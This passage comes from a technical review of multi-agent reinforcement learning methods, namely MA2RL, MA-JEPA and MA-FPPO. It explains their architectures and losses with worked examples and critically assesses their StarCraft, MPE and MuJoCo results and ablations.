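The oldest is the Action Semantics Network (ASN), which scores an attack on an enemy using that enemy's own features, much as MaskMA does. The version in these tests, ASN_G, adds attention so that it can handle any number of entities. UPDeT uses a Transformer instead. It uses the output for the agent itself to score actions such as moving, and the output for each other entity to score acting on that entity.

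DT2GS, introduced by Tian, Chen and colleagues in *Decompose a Task into Generalizable Subtasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is the closest method to MA2RL. Each agent chooses one of four subtasks before choosing an action. A recurrent network selects the subtask based on the entities in view, the previous subtask and its memory of earlier steps. An attention layer then relates the subtask to each entity. After training in battles of eight marines a side, the subtasks corresponded to recognisable behaviours, such as spreading out, hit-and-run attacks and charging. The team's mix of subtasks changed over time in a similar way in marine battles the network had not trained on.

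Across eight transfers to unseen StarCraft maps, DT2GS had a win rate about 22 percentage points higher than UPDeT's and 34 points higher than ASN_G's. It is therefore a strong baseline, and it already contains much of MA2RL's architecture.

### How MA2RL fills in the gaps

At each time step, an agent goes through these steps:

1. Encode each visible entity as a Gaussian distribution in a latent space, using a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's decoder trains by rebuilding the entity's features from a random sample of this distribution.
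2. Multiply the Gaussians of all visible entities to get a single one.
3. Pass a sample from this Gaussian to a recurrent network (a GRU), which also has a memory of earlier steps. It outputs one more Gaussian, representing everything the agent can't see.
4. Multiply the visible and inferred Gaussians to get a combined representation.
5. Choose one of four skills from a sample of the combined representation. This uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which lets gradients pass through a discrete choice.
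6. For each unseen entity, draw a sample from the inferred Gaussian in step 3 and run it through the VAE's decoder. The resulting features replace the zeros in the observation.
7. Pass the completed list of entities and the skill through attention layers, which output the probability of each action.

During training, a second VAE encodes every entity in the true state, and the product of those Gaussians serves as the target. The reconstruction loss is

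$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert y - x \rVert^2 , \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}_{\text{state}} , \quad x \sim \mathcal{N}_{\text{combined}} .$$

The main objective compares latent vectors, so it is latent prediction. The two VAEs' losses are generative because they train the decoders to output entity features.

MA2RL has no pretraining phase. Each round of training updates the policy, the value network and the autoencoders on the same stored experience, so reconstruction is an auxiliary loss. Unlike MA2CL, MA2RL keeps using its predictions after training, because the inferred entities are part of the policy's input. It needs the true state only during training, as the reconstruction target and as an input to the value network. After training, each agent can act on its own information.

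### An example with one hidden enemy

Multiplying Gaussians gives a result of the same size however many there are and in whatever order they come. With means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$, the product has

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} , \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2} .$$

Entities with a small variance count for more, as in the product-of-experts baseline for robot sensors.

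Suppose the latent space has one dimension, and both VAEs encode a visible ally with mean 0 and variance 1, and a hidden enemy with mean 3 and variance 0.5. The full state has a total precision of $1 + 2 = 3$, so its variance is $1/3$ and its mean is $(0 + 6)/3 = 2$. The agent starts with only the ally's Gaussian. If the recurrent network infers a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5 for what the agent can't see, the combined representation matches the target exactly. If it infers a mean of 1 with the same variance, the combined mean is 0.67 instead of 2.

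Since $x$ and $y$ are independent samples, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = (\mu_{\text{state}} - \mu_{\text{combined}})^2 + \sigma_{\text{state}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{combined}}^2 .$$

This equals 0.67 for the perfect inference and 2.44 for the poor one. Under this formula, the network can always reduce the loss by narrowing its Gaussians, even when it can't infer where the enemy is. A VAE normally has an extra term that prevents this, but the published losses don't include one, so the variance is not a reliable measure of how uncertain the agent should be. When several hidden states are possible, the best mean is their average, so MA2RL has the same blending problem as MA2E in the example with three corners.

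According to MA2RL's published equations, every unseen entity's features come from the same Gaussian. If one ally and two enemies are out of sight, their reconstructions differ only through random sampling. The policy therefore receives general information about what is hidden, but no separate estimate of each unit's health and position. Feng and colleagues don't report how accurate these reconstructions are, whereas Kang and colleagues measured MA2E's errors.

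Like MA2E, MA2RL can't recover an enemy the agent has no evidence of, but communication can help. *M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) combines masked state modelling with messages between agents. It estimates how important each dimension of the information is to decisions and to the auxiliary tasks, then uses these estimates to select what to mask and what to share. The mask is therefore partly a design choice again, rather than depending only on what each agent can see.

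### Performance on the training tasks

Feng and colleagues first trained and tested MA2RL on the same maps. They compared it with the three entity-based baselines and MAPPO on two hard StarCraft maps (5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z) and two super-hard ones (3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z). MA2RL's win rate rose faster, varied less between runs and generally ended highest. In MPE's Spread task, its learning curve also rose earliest and fastest. These results appear only as curves, and the 2025 version of the paper, which preceded a February 2026 journal version, doesn't give the number of runs.

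MA2RL attributes its StarCraft gains to maps with many entities and severe partial observability. The maps tested don't support this very well, because they have only 8 to 17 units, while SMAC's largest battles have more than 50. The comparison also lacks an easier or more observable map to show whether the gain shrinks there. Varying the agents' sight range would test the explanation directly. In GlobeDiff's SMACv2 experiment, cutting that range from 9 to 3 barely hurt MAPPO's performance, so hidden units may not be the main difficulty in such battles.

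In a second experiment, one network trained on all three maps in a set at once. The first set was 2s3z, 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and the second was the marine maps 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m and 10m_vs_11m. ASN_G failed to win on the marine maps. MA2RL again converged fastest and had the highest win rate, but DT2GS and UPDeT came close to it by the end, so these results are better evidence of faster learning than of a higher final win rate.

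### Small gains from transfer in MPE

In the MPE transfer tests, a team trained on Spread with three or four agents and an equal number of landmarks, then played with different numbers of both without further training. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Agents in training → test | MA2RL | DT2GS | MA2RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | −110.10 ± 4.61 | −113.06 ± 4.06 | 2.96 |
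| 3 → 4 | −273.96 ± 3.18 | −283.28 ± 7.35 | 9.32 |
| 3 → 5 | −374.37 ± 5.83 | −377.99 ± 7.47 | 3.62 |
| 3 → 6 | −477.23 ± 1.33 | −483.68 ± 8.53 | 6.45 |
| 4 → 2 | −111.27 ± 1.49 | −111.07 ± 3.17 | −0.20 |
| 4 → 3 | −185.78 ± 1.73 | −190.55 ± 4.69 | 4.77 |
| 4 → 5 | −363.20 ± 2.76 | −368.46 ± 5.46 | 5.26 |
| 4 → 6 | −468.67 ± 5.04 | −473.96 ± 7.85 | 5.29 |

MA2RL leads in seven of the eight tests, so the advantage may well be real, but it is never more than about 3%. The gain is 1.3% for transfer from three agents to six, and there is none from four agents to two. The lead is larger than the ± figure for DT2GS in only two tests. The eight results also aren't independent, because each source team presumably supplied four of them.

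Changing the training task had a larger effect in some cases. DT2GS trained with four agents did better than MA2RL trained with three when tested with five or six agents, scoring −473.96 with six. Architecture also had a larger effect. When trained with three agents and tested with six, UPDeT scored −488.97 and ASN_G scored −572.85.

One possible reason for the small margins is that each agent in the standard version of Spread observes the relative positions of all landmarks and teammates. Unless Feng and colleagues restricted the agents' view, the natural mask covered almost nothing, so a method for inferring unseen entities could help only a little.

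### Larger gains from transfer in StarCraft

The StarCraft transfers went from one map to another that was at least as difficult. There were six:

- 2s3z to 3s5z
- 3s_vs_4z to 3s_vs_5z
- 3s5z to 3s5z_vs_3s6z
- 8m_vs_9m to 5m_vs_6m
- 10m_vs_11m to 8m_vs_9m
- 5m_vs_6m to 10m_vs_11m

Feng and colleagues report that MA2RL outperformed all three baselines in these tests. For four of the transfers, they also tested two reduced versions of MA2RL. The first still infers unseen entities and uses them to choose a skill, but doesn't pass the filled-in features to the action layers. The second gives the action layers the inferred information without passing it through the VAE's decoder.

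| Win rate without further training | DT2GS | Full MA2RL | No filled-in entities | No reuse of the VAE decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z → 3s5z | 7.7% | 23.7% | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| 3s5z → 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 46.5% | 60.2% | 67.5% | 26.2% |
| 10m_vs_11m → 8m_vs_9m | 24.2% | 43.2% | 36.2% | 11.5% |
| 5m_vs_6m → 10m_vs_11m | 28.5% | 34.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% |
| Average | 26.7% | 40.4% | 38.4% | 14.0% |

MA2RL's average lead over DT2GS is almost 14 percentage points, a much more convincing gain than in MPE, but its win rates are still modest. After training on 5m_vs_6m, MA2RL won about a third of its battles on 10m_vs_11m. Without training on 10m_vs_11m either, MaskMA won 78.9% and HiSSD won 86.3%, but MaskMA had learned from expert recordings of 11 other maps and HiSSD from recordings of 3. Training on a single map would probably limit any of these methods severely.

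It is also unclear how much a lead without further training matters if a little training is possible. When Feng and colleagues continued training on the new maps, MA2RL reached a given win rate faster than the baselines and had a higher final win rate. However, Tian and colleagues had already found that DT2GS, transferred from 3s5z to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, reached its best performance after 6,400 steps on the new map, while learning that map from scratch took at least six million. Most of the reduction in training from transfer was thus available without a masked autoencoder, and an initial gap like the one between 46.5% and 60.2% could close quickly.

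### What the ablations isolate

Feng and colleagues say that MA2RL's masked autoencoder is the key to asymptotic performance, and that its action decoder, which uses the filled-in entities, is the key to generalisation. Their ablations suggest, if anything, that these roles are reversed.

In the transfer tests, MA2RL scores 14 points higher than DT2GS on average, and the version without filled-in entities keeps about 12 of those points. Filling in the entities before acting therefore adds only about 2 points on average, and on 3s5z_vs_3s6z the version without them beats the full method by 7 points. On the training maps, that version is only slightly better than DT2GS, so the masked autoencoder alone seems to help more with transfer than with final performance on a familiar map.

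The other reduced version did worse than DT2GS on all four transfers, even though it kept the masked autoencoder and its loss. Poorly translated information about unseen units is evidently worse than none. The VAE's decoder has already learned to turn latent samples into entity features, so reusing it gives the action layers input in a familiar form.

Each comparison answers a different question:

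| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| MA2RL and the version without filled-in entities | Whether the action layers receive the inferred features |
| MA2RL and the version without decoder reuse | How the inferred information reaches the action layers |
| The version without filled-in entities and DT2GS | The VAEs, their losses, the reconstruction loss and the input to the skill choice |
| MA2RL and UPDeT, ASN_G or MAPPO | All of the above, as well as the use of skills and other parts of the architecture |

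The third comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the masked autoencoder, but it still replaces several parts at once. Feng and colleagues say they kept the remaining structure the same. But the original DT2GS also feeds the previous subtask into its recurrent network and uses a separate small network to score actions by comparing them with the subtask. If the baseline kept those features, the compared methods also differ in those ways.

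None of the ablations removes only the reconstruction loss. Testing a network with the same VAEs, recurrent memory and action layers, but without that loss, would show whether learning to infer unseen entities helps. Some of the gain could instead come from encoding individual entities better, which the VAE losses would encourage even if every entity were visible.

Feng and colleagues claim in their impact statement that MA2RL "significantly enhances both the asymptotic performance and generalization capabilities" of such models. They are more cautious when discussing the ablations, writing that the masked autoencoder can improve asymptotic performance "to some extent", which fits the close final results in the multi-task tests. The StarCraft transfers better support the claim about generalisation, at least between battles with familiar unit types. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their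 tests cover only variations within one type of game, and that MA2RL needs online interaction, which can be costly outside a simulator.

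## Predicting embeddings instead of observations in a team world model: MA-JEPA

Like most of the team methods so far, MA2RL needs a lot of online interaction. A world model can reduce this need by generating much of the experience that agents train on. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) introduces a world model for teams that predicts the encoded form of each agent's next observation instead of the observation itself. Like MLR, it predicts in latent space, but it predicts future data and uses no masking.

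### Why a team is harder to model

Suppose an enemy has 10 health points left, and marines A and B can each remove 6 with one attack. The enemy survives with 4 if only A attacks, but dies if both do. A model that receives only A's observations and actions can't determine which will happen. If B joined in half of the recorded cases, the model's best prediction is a 50% chance of each outcome, and that prediction becomes outdated as B's policy changes.

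A model that receives both actions can predict the result, but its internal state then combines what A and B observe. A policy trained on that state may depend on information A won't have in a real battle.

Errors also accumulate, because the model bases each prediction on its previous one. Having several agents adds sources of error at every step.

### Earlier models with observation decoders

In *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced MARIE, which combines a model of each agent with a summary of the whole team. An autoencoder compresses each observation into a few discrete codes, and its decoder turns the codes back into observations. A Transformer predicts an agent's next codes from the agent's own history and the team summary. The policy takes reconstructed observations as input,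 so the agents don't have to run the Transformer when they act.

Without the team summary, MARIE did about as well with three agents but clearly worse with larger teams. Zhang and colleagues also tried a single model of the whole team's joint trajectory. It worked with two agents, but its sample efficiency dropped sharply with more than three, and it had at least four times as many parameters.

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) presents MATWM, which also trains its encoder by reconstruction. MATWM simulates each agent's future separately and predicts the teammates' actions from that agent's own history. The simulated futures soon become inconsistent. For example, an enemy may be dead in one and alive in another. MATWM therefore can't use a value function that combines all the agents' simulated states,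 so each agent has its own value function.

On 12 SMAC maps, MATWM won 61.1% of battles on average and MARIE won 57.1%, after 50,000 steps on the nine easier maps and 200,000 on the three harder ones. MARIE was slightly ahead on two of the harder maps. MATWM also learned from images in games with up to 20 agents, but Deihim and colleagues compared it only with model-free methods in those games.

DMAWM is the newest of the three and MA-JEPA's main rival. In *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier models create false correlations between the agents' latent states, either by reconstructing every agent's observation or by relying on communication. DMAWM has a separate module for each agent, which processes only local information, and a shared environment module that generates imagined experience. The environment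 module is trained to reproduce the separate latent states that the agent modules form in real play. DMAWM still has an observation decoder, according to the settings that Kaplowitz and colleagues list. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), a team world model whose agents learn to exchange messages, also predicts observations.

### Joint-embedding prediction

*From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes the three parts of a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA): an encoder for the visible data, a target encoder for the data to be predicted, and a predictor that maps the first encoding to the second. JEPA is trained with the usual latent-prediction loss.

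Researchers used this kind of loss in reinforcement learning before the name existed. EfficientZero, a planning method for single agents, trains its predicted next latent state to match the encoding of the real next observation. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this loss contributed more than either of the method's other two changes.

Kaplowitz and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, MA-JEPA is the first JEPA method for multi-agent reinforcement learning. This is true only in a fairly narrow sense. Huh and Mohapatra had already used an auxiliary loss for predicting the team's next latent state. MAZero (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning*) plans with a team model that moves from one latent state to the next, and none of its six main functions is an observation decoder. MA-JEPA's main novelty is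 how it uses predicted embeddings to generate practice for policies that must later act on local information.

### How MA-JEPA works

All agents share the same networks, but each keeps its own history. In real play, agent $i$ forms the input to its policy as follows:

1. An encoder turns the observation $o_t^i$ into an embedding $e_t^i$.
2. A causal Transformer summarises the agent's earlier latent states and actions in a vector $h_t^i$.
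3. A network called the posterior, $q$, combines $h_t^i$ and $e_t^i$ into a distribution, from which the agent samples a latent state $z_t^i$.
4. The policy receives $s_t^i = (h_t^i, z_t^i)$ and chooses an action.

During training there is also a joint predictor. It receives the states and actions of all agents, and outputs a predicted embedding $\hat{e}_{t+1}^i$ of each agent's next observation. To imagine the next step, the posterior uses this prediction where it would normally use the encoder's output:

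$$\text{real: } z_{t+1}^i \sim q(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}^i, e_{t+1}^i) , \qquad \text{imagined: } \hat{z}_{t+1}^i \sim q(\cdot \mid \hat{h}_{t+1}^i, \hat{e}_{t+1}^i) .$$

In the example with two marines, the joint predictor receives both marines' attacks and should output the embedding of A's view with the enemy gone. A's policy never receives B's state. Information about B reaches it only through a prediction of what A would observe, and the policy gets the same kind of input in imagination as in battle.

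The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each update, its weights become 99% of their old value plus 1% of the main encoder's. Let $\bar{e}_t^i$ be its output, with a stop-gradient, and let $d(x, y)$ be one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each agent's local model has two prediction losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}} = d\big(P_{\text{post}}(s_t^i),\ \bar{e}_t^i\big) , \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = d\big(P_{\text{dyn}}(h_t^i),\ \bar{e}_t^i\big) .$$

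The first encourages the agent's state to retain what it currently observes. The second predicts the same target from the agent's history alone, so the history has to be useful for prediction.

The joint predictor also has two main losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} = d\big(\hat{e}_{t+1}^i,\ \bar{e}_{t+1}^i\big) , \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \text{SmoothL1}\big(\hat{e}_{t+1}^i,\ \text{sg}[e_{t+1}^i]\big) .$$

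SmoothL1 is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear above that. It is needed because the cosine ignores a vector's length. If both encoders output $(3, 4)$ and the joint predictor outputs $(6, 8)$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ is zero, although the posterior would receive values twice as large as they should be. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ is 3, which pushes the prediction back to the right scale.

Further losses train the joint predictor to predict rewards, the end of the episode, which agents are alive and which actions are legal. Others train it on embeddings up to eight steps ahead and on five-step sequences in which the model takes its own predictions as input.

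MA-JEPA has no pretraining phase. The team collects experience with its current policy, the world model trains on that experience, and PPO then trains the policy on imagined sequences of five steps. The value function receives every agent's state during training. In real play, the agents need neither the value function nor the joint predictor.

The joint predictor outputs a single embedding for each agent instead of a distribution, which may be a weakness. If an enemy might move left or right, the best single prediction may lie between the two, like MA2E's average of three corners. The posterior samples $z$ only after this prediction, so sampling may not undo the averaging.

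### Preventing collapse

Collapse to a constant embedding could bring all four losses above to zero. Besides the usual stop-gradient and slow target encoder, MA-JEPA guards against this with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings toward a standard normal distribution. It projects a group of $N$ embeddings onto a random direction $a$, giving the numbers $u_n = a \cdot e_n$, and computes

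$$\mathcal{T} = N \int \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{i} t u_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 e^{-t^2/2} \, dt .$$

The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected embeddings, which completely describes their distribution. The term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard normal. MA-JEPA averages the result over 256 random directions.

If all embeddings are identical, the formula gives at least $0.41N$, or about 410 for 1,000 embeddings. For 1,000 embeddings that really follow a standard normal distribution, it gives about 1 on average. SIGReg has a weight of 0.05, so collapse would add about 20 to the total loss, while none of the cosine losses can exceed 2. (MA-JEPA approximates the integral on a small grid, so its actual values differ.)

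A constant embedding would also make rewards and legal actions harder to predict, so the losses on those predictions discourage collapse too. Kaplowitz and colleagues did not test MA-JEPA without SIGReg, so it is unclear how much SIGReg helps prevent collapse.

They also prove that embedding prediction can preserve the full state in an idealised setting. In this setting, the physical state $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, and after joint action $a$ the next state is normal with mean $B_a z$ for some matrix $B_a$. The embeddings must have mean zero, unit variance and no correlation between dimensions. Under a further condition on the matrices $B_a$, every encoder $h$ with the lowest possible prediction error satisfies $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ only rotates or reflects the state. The proof assumes linear dynamics and actions chosen independently of the state, neither of which holds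 for a trained StarCraft team.

### Results on eight scenarios

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested MA-JEPA on eight SMAC scenarios, with up to three training runs per method and 100 test battles after each run. The table shows mean win rates, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the best result among MAPPO, QMIX and MAT.

| Scenario | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free method |
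|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97.3% (2.5) | 95.7% (5.9) | 100.0% (MAPPO) |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7% (14.5) | 88.0% (7.0) | 31.3% (QMIX) |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0% (1.0) | 92.0% (4.6) | 83.0% (QMIX) |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0% (3.0) | 90.0% (4.6) | 20.7% (MAPPO) |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 95.0% (6.1) | 99.5% (0.7) | 77.0% (MAPPO) |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74.0% (7.5) | 95.7% (2.3) | 0% (all) |
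| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78.3% (9.5) | 75.3% (8.9) | 0% (all) |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0% (3.5) | 50.0% (44.9) | 0% (all) |

MA-JEPA leads DMAWM on four maps, ties on one and trails on three. DMAWM's average over all eight is slightly higher, at 85.8% against 84.0%. Most of the differences are small for so few runs, and some entries have fewer than three runs. DMAWM's 99.5% on so_many_baneling must come from two, because three whole-number percentages can't average 99.5.

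MA-JEPA's largest lead is on corridor. DMAWM's standard deviation there implies that its best and worst runs were more than 80 points apart, so MA-JEPA's advantage is mainly that it learned more reliably.

MA-JEPA's clearest loss is on 3s_vs_4z. Kaplowitz and colleagues also report weak and variable results, not included in their table, on the similar map 3s_vs_5z. Both maps require kiting, in which a unit repeatedly approaches, shoots and retreats. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this pattern extends beyond the five steps the model imagines, and that the latent state doesn't capture it consistently. The short horizon can't be the whole explanation, because DMAWM imagines only four steps and wins 95.7% of battles on 3s_vs_4z. The latent state may still be a problem, and they plan to study it.

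### Which errors should shape the agents' states

In the full method, the joint predictor's errors also adjust the local networks that produce the agents' states. Some of this training signal comes from predicting outcomes, meaning rewards, the end of the episode and which agents are alive. The rest comes from predicting embeddings, at a tenth of the strength. Kaplowitz and colleagues switched these signals on and off on three maps, with three runs each:

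| Joint errors that adjust the local networks | Mean win rate |
|---|---|
| Outcomes and embeddings | 77.0% |
| Outcomes only | 71.1% |
| Embeddings only | 69.8% |
| Neither | 73.9% |

The MA-JEPA paper suggests that the two signals complement each other, since outcomes emphasise what matters for winning and embeddings emphasise what helps prediction. But the version with neither signal did better than the versions with only one. Removing the embedding signal hurt performance on 2s3z and helped on 3s_vs_4z, while removing the outcome signal did the opposite. With three runs per version and standard deviations as large as those in the main table, chance could account for much of this.

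All four versions still train the joint predictor on embeddings, and the local model keeps its own embedding losses, so none replaces embedding prediction with reconstruction.

### Embeddings or architecture

The comparison with DMAWM doesn't isolate the effect of embedding prediction either, because the two models differ in other ways that could help or hurt performance. MA-JEPA's history vector has 4,096 numbers, compared with 512 for DMAWM. The models also differ in how they model time, how they generate imagined experience, how many auxiliary losses they use and how strongly they encourage exploration.

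Comparing MA-JEPA with older models would be even more misleading. On MMM and 2c_vs_64zg, Zhang and colleagues reported median win rates of 25.0% and 23.6% for MARIE at the same budgets, far below MA-JEPA's 91.0% and 78.3%. This gap is weak evidence that removing the decoder helps, because DMAWM, which has a decoder, reached 90.0% and 75.3%.

SMAC may also be poorly suited to showing a large effect, because its observations are compact readings that contain no visual detail for a decoder to waste capacity reconstructing. Huh and Mohapatra's tests also used mostly compact readings, and raw and latent targets gave similar results there.

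A clean test would train the same team model twice, once to predict embeddings and once to reconstruct observations. Single-agent researchers have come closer to such a test. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) removed the image decoder from DreamerV3, a leading single-agent world model, and added a Transformer that predicts the next embedding. Both agents used the same code base, model size and number of steps, with five runs per task. The new agent's final returns were much higher than DreamerV3's on four 3D navigation tasks that require memory, and the two did about equally well on the Control Suite.

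When Bredis and colleagues kept the Transformer but made it match the current embedding instead of the next one, the gain almost disappeared. Predicting the future therefore seems to matter more than avoiding pixels. Even this comparison is imperfect, because DreamerV3 has no such Transformer.

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, found a smaller difference in Crafter, a lightweight version of Minecraft. Their embedding-based variant of DreamerV3 had an achievement score of 16.2%, against a published 14.5% for the original, but the difference was not significant. Its total reward was lower, at 9.8 against 11.7. The score fell to 3.2% with neither reconstruction nor embedding prediction, so using either one mattered far more than the choice between them. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares reconstruction with two embedding objectives while keeping the recurrent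 dynamics and policy training the same, a design that would also suit teams.

### What 400,000 steps can show

MA-JEPA uses the same budgets that Zhang and colleagues set for MARIE to create a "low data regime" like that of the 100,000-step Atari benchmark. At these budgets, every model-free method scored zero on the three hardest maps in the table. These scores reflect slow early learning rather than a limit on final performance, since Hu and colleagues' QMIX reached 100% on both corridor and 2c_vs_64zg with much longer training.

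QMIX was at a particular disadvantage because, in Kaplowitz and colleagues' settings, its agents gradually reduce random exploration over 100,000 steps, which is the entire budget on six of the eight maps.

MA-JEPA's results are good evidence that it is more sample-efficient than model-free methods, but its win rate on corridor was only 66% when training stopped. It might keep rising with more steps, or errors in the imagined experience might hold it below the level QMIX eventually reaches. Kaplowitz and colleagues extended training only for MAPPO, to one million steps. They also give no training times, so it is unclear whether using fewer real steps makes up for the computation needed to train a large world model and generate imagined battles.

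## Generative pretraining followed by online team learning: MA-FPPO

MA-JEPA reduces the need for real experience by generating practice for its agents. Another way is to train a policy on recordings of earlier teams and then improve it through online play. MaskMA uses only recordings, while *MA-FPPO* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pretrains on them with a generative method called flow matching, then continues online with PPO for up to 100 million steps.

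*Offline-to-Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Offline Value Function Memory and Sequential Exploration* (2024) had already combined recorded team data with online learning, but it focused on value functions. MA-FPPO uses generative pretraining, and its online runs are long enough to provide some evidence about final performance.

### Flow matching

Recordings often contain several good actions for the same situation. Suppose robots can pass an obstacle by steering left (−1) or right (+1), and the recorded robots did each half the time. A network that imitates them with a squared-error loss will output the average, 0, and drive into the obstacle. Flow matching instead trains a network to turn random noise into one of the recorded actions:

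1. Take an agent's local information $h$ and its recorded action $a$.
2. Draw noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution and a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the noise and the action into a point $x_\tau$ on the straight line between them.
4. Give the network $h$, $x_\tau$ and $\tau$, and train it to output $a - z$, the velocity that carries the noise to the action in one unit of time.

The loss is

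$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(h, x_\tau, \tau) - (a - z) \rVert^2 , \qquad x_\tau = (1-\tau) z + \tau a .$$

If the action is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the velocity is 1.0. At $\tau = 0.3$ the network receives $x_\tau = 0.1$ and should output 1.0. An output of 0.7 would give a loss of 0.09.

To generate an action, the trained network moves fresh noise along the predicted velocity in ten small steps. In the obstacle example, a point at +0.5 halfway through the steps probably belongs to a path ending at +1, so the best velocity there is about +0.52, and at −0.5 it is about −0.52. Positive noise therefore ends up near +1 and negative noise near −1, so the network rarely outputs 0.

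This objective is generative because the network learns the distribution of the recorded actions. But it is closer to imitation learning than to masked autoencoding, since the network never reconstructs an observation.

### From a flow teacher to an online policy

Taking ten steps per decision is slow, so MA-FPPO follows a procedure from Lee, Lee and Zhang's *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025). They first trained a flow model of the whole team's joint action, then trained a separate policy for each agent to reproduce that agent's part of the joint action in a single step. On StarCraft, these policies ran about 14.5 times faster than earlier methods based on diffusion models.

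MA-FPPO's teacher, a flow model, receives only one agent's local information, so the flow loss itself doesn't link one agent's actions to another's. For example, two agents might be carrying a table towards two doors that recorded pairs of agents used equally often. If the two draw their noise independently, they will choose different doors half the time.

Pretraining lasts for one million updates and trains three components together. The teacher learns by flow matching. A pair of value networks learns from the recorded rewards to estimate the return of each action. A student network $g(h, z)$ learns to reproduce the teacher's ten-step output in one step, and also to prefer actions with a high estimated value. The total loss is

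$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathcal{L}_Q + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Q$ trains the value networks, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ makes the student match the teacher, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$ pushes it toward high-valued actions. The last of these, value guidance, depends on rewards. MA-FPPO's pretraining is therefore generative but not purely self-supervised.

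Online learning keeps only the student. PPO needs to know how likely an action was under the old and new policies, which is hard to compute when different noise values can lead to the same action. Zou and colleagues therefore fix the student's noise at zero and add ordinary exploration:

$$a_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(g(h_i, 0),\ \sigma^2\big) ,$$

with actions clipped to the legal range and a learned $\sigma$ that starts at 0.2. In StarCraft, the student's outputs become probabilities over the legal actions. PPO then trains the student with a new centralised value function, much as in MAPPO. A small penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its pretrained version.

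With the noise fixed, the online policy has one preferred action for each situation, so it can no longer steer left half the time and right half the time. Any lasting benefit of generative pretraining therefore has to come from a better starting point.

### Comparison with learning from scratch

The tests cover StarCraft, MPE and Multi-Agent MuJoCo, with recorded data of several quality levels for most tasks. The most useful baseline is MAPPO with the same network architecture and randomly initialized weights. Across 38 comparisons with equal numbers of online steps, MA-FPPO's returns were on average 29.8% higher than this baseline's. The paper also reports a 52.8% average gain over the best offline methods, but those methods had no online training, so the gain can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

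The 29.8% figure excludes the resources used to collect the recordings and run the million pretraining updates. It also rests on fewer than 38 independent results, because the study has only 16 tasks and uses one from-scratch run as the baseline for several sets of recordings. MAPPO did well on some tasks by itself.

The from-scratch agents also had no penalty for moving away from a pretrained policy. This difference probably doesn't inflate MA-FPPO's advantage. Zou and colleagues removed the penalty from MA-FPPO on two tasks, Spread and HalfCheetah, using recordings of two quality levels for each. Final returns rose in three of the four settings and fell by about 1% in the other.

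The effect of recording quality differs widely between tasks:

| Return after 50 million online steps | Best recordings | Medium | Worst recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (normalised) | 116.9 | 87.5 | 128.6 |
| Tag (normalised) | 205.0 | 159.9 | 228.2 |
| World (normalised) | 244.5 | 172.6 | 273.5 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 17.7 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 11,713 | 5,764 | 1,804 |

The first three tasks are from MPE, where a normalised score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a reference expert. Teams pretrained on the worst MPE recordings, which are of random play, ended up ahead of teams pretrained on expert play. On Spread, the penalty explains much of the poor result with medium recordings. Without it, the score rises to about 117, level with the result from expert recordings.

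On HalfCheetah, removing the penalty from the medium-data run made almost no difference, but better recordings led to much higher returns. The starting point can evidently have a large effect on a team's returns after 50 million steps, but this shows the value of good recordings more than that of flow matching.

### Flow pretraining and plain imitation

To test the pretraining method, Zou and colleagues replaced it with ordinary imitation and kept the online algorithm the same:

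| Final return, 50 million online steps | Flow pretraining | Imitation pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, expert recordings | 577.02 | 568.19 | 1.6% |
| Spread, medium recordings | 471.99 | 416.78 | 13.2% |
| HalfCheetah, good recordings | 11,712.77 | 10,989.10 | 6.6% |
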